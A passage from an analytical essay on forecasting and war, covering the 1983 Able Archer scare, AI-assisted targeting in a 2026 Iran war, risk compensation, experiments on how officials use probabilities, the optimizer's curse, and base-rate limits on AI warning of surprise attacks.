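With a list that long, false alarms were almost inevitable. Suppose each indicator had a 1% chance of appearing in a given fortnight for an innocent reason, independently of the others. On average, about three would appear each fortnight, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Something like this happened in late October 1983, when Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and a surge of coded messages between Washington and London. The bases had tightened security because a bomb had killed American servicemen in Beirut. The messages were about the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

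The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they didn't believe it. The reports frightened Moscow, which asked for more. Two of Gordievsky's colleagues, who were closer to the evidence than headquarters was, complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong to fear an American attack. They suspected that their own station's alarmist reports were partly to blame.

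### How close did Able Archer come to war?

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated a move through every stage of alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very poor. It had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany.

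The Soviet military reacted far more strongly than usual. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to delivery units, flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and grounded most flights from November 4 to 10, apparently to keep aircraft ready for combat. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports, based on signals intelligence, that the alert of one Soviet air army included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to respond with one of his own.

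The Board concluded that Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It was more cautious about the exercise itself. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO attack, but said the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. American intelligence saw no sign of the huge mobilization it would have expected before a war.

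The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), thinks the danger is a myth. He notes that the Politburo spent its first meeting after Able Archer on domestic business, although it had held an emergency session over the Korean airliner. Several senior Soviet officials later said the exercise had never come to their attention. A Stasi spy inside NATO reported that the alliance wasn't preparing for war, and Soviet officers were monitoring the channels that would have carried a real launch order. According to Miles, the Soviets ended their alert on November 9, just as the exercise reached simulated nuclear use, which would be hard to explain if anyone thought it was cover for an attack. The Board dates the end of the alert to November 11.

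Both sides cite some of the same evidence. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told the chief of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but wasn't willing to start one. Miles takes this as a sign that Andropov understood American caution. The National Security Archive stresses that Andropov then said he might be wrong. Both also cite General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces, who said that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise, and also that his forces went on combat alert.

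Both sides agree that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, so there is little support for the popular story that the world came within minutes of nuclear war. Miles is less convincing on whether the episode was safe. The KGB's archives remain closed. The Stasi shredded many of its files in 1989 and kept some that made its officers look competent and peaceable, so the surviving record may make events seem calmer than they were. Crews were also handling real nuclear weapons, and a war could have started at their level without a decision by the Politburo.

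It is harder to say how much RYaN contributed. Miles argues that it was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN hadn't been made, and the Stasi didn't begin collecting for it in earnest until 1985. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign spies, thought it a waste of time. However, this evidence mostly concerns the plan to analyze warning signs by computer, and the index of national power may have been a separate and older system. The Board's account of the index is also weak because it relies on sources whose names are still secret. The orders to KGB stations are the best-documented part of the program. They did produce alarming reports, but nobody has shown that those reports caused the military alert.

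American forecasters also did badly. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders didn't see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, although the agencies knew very little about how those leaders made decisions. The Board recommended that in such cases analysts rate each possible explanation both for how likely it is and for how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. If analysts had seen only a 20% chance that the Soviet fear was real, NATO should still have run the exercise as though it were. Ignoring a real fear could have led to nuclear war, while respecting one that didn't exist would only have made the exercise somewhat less realistic.

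### Iran, 2026

About a week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies, judged that even a large assault was unlikely to bring down the Iranian government. Nine months later that government is still in power, although the opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. His son now leads the country.

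President Donald Trump may have disbelieved this forecast or thought it irrelevant. A leader who mainly wanted to destroy missiles and nuclear sites could have believed the whole forecast and still attacked.

AI's part in carrying out the war is much clearer. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, or about one every 86 seconds. After a month the total had reached 13,000.

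One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed to several news organizations that the United States was involved, but the Pentagon hasn't released the findings of its investigation. According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

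These explanations point to different failures. Outdated intelligence can kill civilians without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after targeting staff relied on old maps. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, puts more weight on the pace of the strikes, which left people very little time to check each target. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, failed to flag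 an old record, or passed along an earlier human mistake.

By late November, the war showed no sign of ending. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers still using the effectively blockaded Strait of Hormuz. Public support in the United States was falling, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in the November 3 midterm elections. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla (2026) counts the AI-assisted air campaign as another failure of strategic air power.

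In July, according to Axios, the American commander in the region told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. George Ball had warned about the same problem in 1964, after the SIGMA II war game. Maven helped American forces get through a target list faster than any air force before them, but it wasn't built to estimate whether Iran would give in afterwards.

No public evidence shows that AI influenced the decision to attack. Former officials quoted by Newsweek say the systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do, although the headline suggests that AI let Trump down. Feldstein suggests AI may have had an indirect influence. He thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and a president who expected AI to deliver a quick win would have had one more reason to start a war. This is plausible, and Defense Secretary Pete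 Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" military a month earlier, but no witness or document has linked such an expectation to Trump's order. Evidence may yet appear, since the American review of the KGB's model stayed secret for 25 years.

### What the leaders did with the forecasts

| Tool | Result | How it held up | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's mock cabinet, 1941 | Early victories, then defeat | Mostly right | Leaders went to war anyway |
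| SIGMA II, 1964 | Bombing wouldn't stop North Vietnam | Right | Johnson escalated anyway |
| Hamlet Evaluation System, 1967 | Two-thirds of the population relatively secure | Too optimistic | Supported claims of progress |
| KGB's power index, 1984 | Soviet power at 45% of American power | The number was plausible, but the feared attack never came | Unclear |
| National Intelligence Council, 2026 | Iran's government unlikely to fall | Right so far | Trump attacked anyway |
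| Maven, 2026 | Targets and strike plans | Very fast; its part in the Minab strike is disputed | Sped up the war, with no known effect on the decision to start it |

The three forecasts that a war or bombing campaign would have disappointing results were all sound, but none prevented the war or campaign. The two systems that reduced a whole conflict to a score were much less reliable, but their results matched what their users already believed. Andropov was worried about American intentions before the KGB's stations began sending fortnightly reports, and Johnson's officials were looking for progress before the hamlet ratings indicated any.

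Tojo and Johnson had good forecasts, which counts against the argument that leaders stumble into disaster for lack of them. But both men could find reasons to doubt what they were told, because the Japanese study came from trainees and SIGMA II was a single game. Leaders would find it harder to dismiss an AI system that had answered thousands of public questions and matched the best human forecasters. They would also find it harder to blame the result on a stubborn player, because analysts could run the same question hundreds of times with different assumptions.

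Even a good forecasting record might not be enough to prevent a war. The National Intelligence Council is the most senior analytical body in American intelligence, and its forecast didn't prevent the war either. The Japanese case also suggests that a government with several sets of numbers can choose the set it likes. Cheap AI forecasts could give leaders many more to choose from.

These cases can't show how often forecasts prevent wars, because each is well known for having ended in war or a serious scare. Suppose leaders received a hundred accurate warnings that a war would go badly, and heeded ninety of them. Few historians would write about those ninety, because no war followed. The well-known cases would be the ten in which leaders ignored the warning.

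Planning tools have probably kept some leaders from going to war. In 1954, when French forces faced defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, the American army estimated that winning a war there would take at least seven of its divisions. President Dwight Eisenhower decided not to intervene. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, later claimed that the estimate had played a considerable part in that decision. But Britain had refused to join, and congressional leaders didn't want the United States to go in without allies, so Eisenhower might have made the same choice without the estimate.

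## Do leaders take more risks when they trust precise forecasts?

Tojo and Johnson ignored good forecasts and so got no benefit from them. A leader who trusts such forecasts might avoid a disastrous war, but might also take gambles that used to look too dangerous. Economists call this second response risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one seems safer or better understood. Much of the research on it concerns drivers.

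### Safer cars and riskier driving

In the 1960s the US government began requiring carmakers to install seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels, and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) and found signs that drivers had started taking more risks. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that the rules hadn't reduced deaths. In his analysis, extra deaths among pedestrians and other people outside cars offset any lives saved inside them.

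Other researchers doubted that the effect was so large. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and other required features substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers offset some of the benefit, but that the direct effect of the safety devices was much larger. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests have found some offsetting but relied on aggregate data such as national totals. Totals can't show whether the people who drove more dangerously were the ones with safer cars.

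Racing drivers seem to respond more strongly to safer cars than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety improvements left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. One likely reason is that speeding helps a racing driver win but saves an ordinary driver only a few minutes.

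Leaders may respond to lower risk more like racing drivers than like commuters. Some have a lot to gain from a successful gamble, including the private benefits that war can bring them. They would also know that the risk had fallen because they would see it in the forecast, whereas many motorists never notice that their windshield is stronger. And much of the harm from a failed gamble falls on other people, as it did on pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

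Suppose a leader takes two gambles a decade, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. AI then helps the leader find versions of these gambles with only a 3% chance of disaster. If the leader still takes two, the total risk falls to about 6%. But if the leader takes eight because each one looks safe, the total risk is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, which is higher than it was before AI helped.

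This happens only if the response is strong. With up to six gambles a decade, the country would still be safer than it was originally, and the risk would pass 19% only at seven. A leader who doubled the number of gambles would offset some of the improvement, but most of the benefit would remain, much as Crandall and Graham found with cars.

### Do numbers make officials bolder?

Many intelligence agencies avoid stating probabilities as numbers, partly because they fear that numbers make guesswork look scientific. If they are right, a precise forecast could encourage leaders to act on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this idea in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials at two advanced military education programs. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest included foreign officers and civilians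 from intelligence agencies and the State Department. Another 3,017 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks.

In the first experiment, participants read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. The researchers randomly gave some participants the odds in words and others the same odds in percentages. They also varied whether the odds were good, middling or poor. Participants then used separate seven-point scales to rate their support for each operation and for waiting for more information.

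In the middle version of the hostage scenario, the militant group ISIS is holding three American aid workers. There is a 65% chance that they are in a particular compound in Syria. If they are, special forces have an 80% chance of rescuing them alive. There is also a 50% chance that ISIS will wound or kill American soldiers. Participants who got words instead of numbers read "likely", "very likely" and "even chance".

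| Participants | What they read | Change in support with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All scenarios | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| 1,458 online participants | All scenarios | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Numbers didn't make any of these groups bolder overall. They made the online participants more cautious, but made no clear difference to the first group of officials across all the scenarios. That group's support for the hostage rescue fell sharply, but this was one of nine results, one for each combination of operation and odds. With nine independent tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look statistically significant by luck. However, the second group of officials read only that combination and reacted almost the same way, so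 the effect is probably real for the hostage rescue. Numbers also raised the second group's support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

The researchers leave open why this happened. Officials given percentages may have worked out the overall odds. The rescue works only if the hostages are in the compound and the soldiers can get them out, so its chance of success is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. Officials given only the words "likely" and "very likely" couldn't do this calculation, and the words together sound much better than even odds.

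This is good evidence that precise numbers alone don't embolden officials. But the study doesn't fully test risk compensation, because it compared two ways of stating the same odds. When the researchers changed the odds, participants generally supported the operations with good odds and opposed those with poor ones. That is sensible, but it means that forecasts of lower risk could lead to more gambles.

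The researchers also told participants that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A leader might feel less doubt about an AI system with a strong record.

### "A fair chance"

Vague wording can embolden leaders too. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success." David Gray, the officer who drafted their report, meant "fair" as a warning. He later said that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten, according to Friedman (2019) in *War and Chance*.

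Defense Secretary Robert McNamara understood it that way. But the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and President John F. Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it. In April about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

People still disagree about what the phrase means. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asks people at its workshops to put a number on it, the answers range from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*. The median is twice the figure Gray had in mind.

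Verbal estimates lose information even when readers agree on their meaning. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match the phrases that intelligence analysts commonly use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

Writing "30%" would have prevented Kennedy's misunderstanding, but it might not have prevented the invasion. McNamara knew the chiefs thought the plan would probably fail, and still considered it the best opportunity the United States would get to remove Castro. The report also warned that the supply plans were "marginal at best" and that success depended on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. It assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, which planners later moved to the Bay of Pigs, so even a clear number would have applied to a different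 operation.

In 2011, President Barack Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their answers ranged from 30% to 95%, and Obama reportedly said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion." An AI system could combine such estimates into one forecast, which would be easier to use but could hide disagreement among well-informed people.

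### When officials make their own estimates

Officials had more trouble with numbers when they had to produce the estimates themselves. In their second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some officials answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain". Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and their Brier scores were 14% worse.

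The size of this gap depends on how the researchers convert phrases into numbers, and it ranges from 6% to 11% under other methods. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters. Among officials who scored better than the median, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Jeffrey Friedman then gave similar surveys to a much larger group, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he reports that when these officials called a statement 90% likely, it was true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They did know something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out the value of that knowledge.

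The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whichever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across many such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%.

Rival governments could make the same mistake if each asks its analysts how likely it is to win. In the earlier example of the disputed province, ten extra points would rule out a deal if each side expected war to cost it less than 5.

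Before some of the surveys, Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, with a graph of the results and a note that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who didn't receive the explanation. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from less extreme answers.

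That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. They took the survey immediately after the training, so the benefit may not last.

Officials would presumably work harder on a real intelligence assessment than on a survey. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. But effort may not help when leaders rely on intuition. Friedman says senior officials in George W. Bush's administration did so when they assumed Iraq would be easy to stabilize after an invasion.

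### Would officials trust an AI forecast?

A well-calibrated AI system could help overconfident officials if they accepted its forecasts. An official who is 90% sure an attack will succeed and then reads a forecast of 60% has to decide whether to believe the forecast or their own estimate.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, but this leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If leaders follow the same pattern, the riskiest period may come after they have started using AI but before they have learned where it fails. However, the participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much easier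 than judging whether to start a war.

None of these experiments tested real leaders making decisions that could end in catastrophe. The stakes might make leaders more careful than officials filling in a survey, or the pressure of a crisis might make them less careful. No public evidence shows that AI forecasts influenced the decision to attack Iran in 2026, so that case doesn't settle the question.

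The experiments also didn't give officials a forecaster whose past accuracy they could check. This is a serious gap, because a strong record is the best reason to trust an AI system but could also tempt a leader to rely on it too heavily. The officials judged hypothetical operations without seeing how any turned out, so the results can't show whether a few successful gambles would lead someone to take more.

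### The best of a thousand plans

Even a leader who is right to trust a forecasting system can become too optimistic by using it to compare many plans. Every estimate contains some error, and the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

A planner is choosing between two plans that each have a 50% chance of success. Each estimate is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The planner picks the plan with the higher estimate, which is 60% three times out of four and 40% otherwise. On average, the chosen plan therefore looks 5 points better than it is, although neither estimate is biased by itself.

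Comparing more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose *n* plans are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The highest estimate will be too high by *σ* × *m*(*n*) on average, where *m*(*n*) is the expected value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Plans compared | *m*(*n*) | Standard deviation of errors | Average overestimate for the best-looking plan |
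|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5 points | 16 points |

An AI system that halved the errors would also halve the overestimate, as long as planners still compared ten plans. But if they used its speed to compare a thousand, the overestimate would be slightly larger than before. A plan with a 50% chance of success would appear to have a 66% chance.

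The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that the curse doesn't mean the planner chose badly. If all the plans are equally good, picking any of them does no harm. The harm comes when the leader compares the chosen plan with not attacking. A leader who would go to war only with at least a 60% chance of success would approve the plan in this example, even though its true chance is 50%. Planners could search just as hard for peaceful options, but a staff told to find the best way to attack has little reason to.

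The overestimate is smaller when some plans are better than others, because the planner is then more likely to choose the best one. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, their 2007 correction raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses Smith and Winkler's examples to explain that shared errors also reduce the curse. This probably matters for AI, because a system that produces a thousand plans may use the same estimate of enemy morale in all of them. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the 16-point overestimate would fall to 8. But if the system had misjudged the enemy's morale, all thousand estimates would still be wrong in the same direction.

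Smith and Winkler's solution is to combine each estimate with what the planner already knew about similar plans. Suppose such plans' true chances of success average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the system's errors have the same standard deviation. The planner should then move each estimate halfway toward 50%, treating 66% as 58%.

Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get these background figures. This is a serious objection for war, because few past wars are similar enough to provide them. A planner without good figures could instead use a second system, built on different data and assumptions, to assess only the chosen plan. The second system's errors didn't affect the choice of plan, so they wouldn't systematically make it look better than it is.

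## Could AI put an end to surprise attack?

A government planning an attack can be misled by its own estimates, while its target's problem is noticing the attack in time. If AI solved that problem, many attacks would lose their appeal, because attackers often need surprise to win quickly or to win at all.

### Where warnings fail

A warning works only if someone collects signs of the attack, analysts interpret them correctly, leaders believe the analysts, and the armed forces respond in time. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses a similar chain of steps, devised by the strategist Thomas Mahnken, to explain several famous surprises.

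The US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Japan's carriers kept radio silence while stations on land sent false messages, and a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii assumed the carriers were still in home waters. On the morning of the attack, army radar detected the Japanese aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the duty officer took them for a flight of American bombers due that morning. The army's commander in Hawaii had prepared mainly for sabotage, so his aircraft were parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

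In October 1973, just before the Yom Kippur War, Israel could see Egyptian troops gathering at the Suez Canal. But its intelligence analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli attacks deep inside Egypt. They called this belief "the Concept". Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, was therefore watching Egypt's airfields, while Egypt planned to send its army across the canal without first bombing Israel's air bases. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves. It began a partial call-up on the morning of October 6, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

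Fifty years later, Israel had even better information. It obtained Hamas's plan for a large raid from Gaza more than a year before the attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Officials dismissed the plan as "aspirational" and beyond Hamas's abilities.

American and British agencies warned their governments three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. French and German officials saw much of the same evidence but didn't believe Vladimir Putin was serious. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

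| Attack | Collecting signs | Interpreting them | Persuading leaders | Responding in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Partial: the US lost track of the carriers | Failed: analysts expected an attack elsewhere | Partial: commanders expected war, but not in Hawaii | Failed |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Worked | Failed until the last day | Too late | Too late |
| October 7, 2023 | Worked: Israel had the plan | Failed | Failed | Failed |
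| Ukraine, 2022 | Worked | Worked in Washington and London, failed in Paris and Berlin | Mixed | Partial |

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that a warning can partly succeed, and that analysts can do well even when leaders ignore them. In Ukraine, for example, President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the danger in public, and the country began calling up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion. But its forces moved many aircraft and air-defense units shortly before Russia attacked, so the first strikes missed them.

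### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation of these failures in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence that pointed to the coming attack "signals" and irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". American intelligence had many signals in 1941, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. It also had a lot of noise, much of which suggested that Japan would strike Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. The signals look obvious now because everyone knows what happened next, but analysts in November 1941 had to pick them out without that knowledge.

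The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), he argued that leaders had caused the worst failures more often than analysts or spies. Leaders are busy, have their own theories and must act on evidence that supports more than one reading. Reforms may help a little, but many fix one problem but create another. If analysts warn more readily, they will miss fewer attacks, but they will also raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore warnings.

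AI looks well suited to Wohlstetter's problem, since computers are good at sorting a few relevant items from a mass of irrelevant ones. It is less obvious how AI would help with Betts's problem.

### What AI adds at each step

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examines what AI could do for American and British intelligence agencies. The report, for the Special Competitive Studies Project (an American think tank) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, draws on a review of existing tools and interviews with officials, academics and companies.

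AI's clearest benefit is in collecting signs of a coming attack. It can translate local news, compare satellite images around the clock and watch countries that agencies have no staff to follow. It can also draw on unusual sources, such as dating apps, which can reveal where soldiers are. But AI can't analyze information that nobody has collected. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days in 1962 because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union hadn't put offensive missiles there, partly because the Soviets had never done anything like that before.

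Interpretation is harder because wars are rare and each has its own causes. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the price of bread matters more to stability in Egypt, while oil matters more in Nigeria. They found that most collections of conflict data held dozens or hundreds of examples, but researchers would like tens of thousands. Among the tools they reviewed, more specific predictions covered shorter time horizons. Some tools scored a country's instability years ahead, but those that predicted where an event would happen did so only days or weeks ahead.

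The report concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical crises. AI forecasters have improved greatly since then, though mostly on public questions where nobody is hiding the answer. The report also suggests testing warning systems on past surprises, using only what analysts knew at the time. That would be difficult with a language model, because its training data includes accounts of what happened, such as hundreds about Pearl Harbor.

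In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect AI to combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents in a single system that officials can question. They tested these abilities in a preliminary uplift study, which measures how much AI improves people's performance on a task. The paper focuses on questions about facts on the ground. Better answers to those would help analysts collect and interpret signs of an attack, but they wouldn't show how often a system raises false alarms or whether a president would listen to it.

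Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, said that intelligence officers given three wishes would ask to know everything, to be believed and to influence policy for the good. The remark opens a book from the National Intelligence University (2026). AI helps most with the first wish. It may help a little with the second, because a leader can ask a system to show its evidence or to repeat the analysis without a favorite assumption. In 1973, for example, Israeli leaders could have asked how likely war was if the Concept was wrong, but someone would still have had to think of asking. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that earlier warning can even make persuasion harder, because leaders may decide that a distant threat can wait.

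AI can also speed up the response by listing likely next moves and drafting options within minutes. It helps mainly by letting the response start earlier, since it can't make reservists reach the front any faster.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 1,000, or about once in 19 years, and a system catches 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, it will produce an average of 0.95 correct alarms and 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 false ones. Only 0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98), or about 4.5%, of its alarms will be correct.

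If attacks come in a fraction *p* of weeks, and the system catches a fraction *h* of them and raises a false alarm in a fraction *f* of the other weeks, the chance that an alarm is right is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

| Attacks caught | False alarms in quiet weeks | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

Catching almost every attack hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. Reducing false alarms raises that share enormously, but even if a system errs in only one of every 1,000 weeks with an attack and one of every 1,000 weeks without one, half its alarms are false.

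An alarm with a 4.5% chance of being right is still valuable, because it means an attack is 45 times as likely as in an average week. If moving aircraft to scattered bases would prevent losses 100 times its cost in an attack, a government should do it whenever the chance of attack is above 1%. A full mobilization costs far more and can also alarm the other side. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) studied how each side's fear could increase the other's. The KGB's search for warning signs in the 1980s shows how a warning system can add to that fear.

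Leaders who respond to false alarms may also start to ignore later warnings. In the spring of 1973, Israel's military chief of staff took expensive precautions after reports that Egypt was about to attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said that war was unlikely, and no war came. Because he had been right, his opinion carried more weight in October, when he again said that war was unlikely and Egypt attacked.

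An alarm is more likely to be right during a crisis. If the chance of attack in a given week has risen to 1 in 20, alarms from the 95% system will be right 71% of the time. A second system of the same quality would also help. If both raised the alarm in an ordinary week and their errors were independent, the chance of an attack would be about 69%. In practice the errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a large military exercise could cause false alarms in both systems at once.

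### How attackers adapt

An attacker can make the alarms less accurate without hiding its forces. From the late 1960s, Egypt held yearly exercises near the canal that simulated an invasion, and Israeli analysts came to expect troops there every autumn. If a rival's exercises raised the 95% system's false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

Egypt also planted contradictory evidence. It called up reservists for the 1973 exercise, which would have been a serious warning at any other time of year, and then announced on October 4 that it was sending 20,000 of them home. Egypt only had to create enough doubt to delay Israel's call-up of its own reserves by two days.

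False data may become the most common of these methods because AI makes it so easy to produce. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) suggests that better analysis may offset the greater ease of forgery, but adds that the more a country relies on AI to read its data, the more its rivals gain by corrupting that data. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's near-term military value as "find and fool", because AI is excellent at finding hidden objects and can itself be tricked.

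People can learn to catch some forgeries. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgments about whether images were real or AI-generated, and training made them better at it. But an attacker would choose the most convincing forgery available and could mix it with genuine images.

### Saving a surprise for the right moment

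A good way of fooling an enemy often works only once, so an attacker has to decide when to use it. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models this choice. The attacker has a resource, such as a double agent or a routine that the enemy has learned to trust. The stakes vary from one occasion to the next. Using the resource may expose it, but the enemy might also discover it while the attacker waits. The best rule is to wait until the stakes pass a certain threshold.

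Suppose nine crises in ten are small and one in ten is large, and that surprise is worth 1 in a small crisis and 20 in a large one. The attacker has a trick that works only once. Each time the attacker waits, there is a 5% chance that the enemy will discover the trick before the next crisis. If the attacker holds back in a small crisis, there is a 66% chance that the trick will still be available when a large one comes. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.66 × 20 = 13, while using the trick now is worth 1.

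On average, nine small crises will pass before the first large one. The attacker will behave predictably in all nine, and the victim may conclude that its forecasts are excellent. But the attacker has been waiting to spoil the tenth forecast, which matters most. This is why Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

Britain did something similar in the Second World War. It controlled German spies who sent home mostly accurate but harmless reports for years. By 1944 Germany trusted these agents, and they helped persuade it that the main Allied landing would come near Calais instead of in Normandy.

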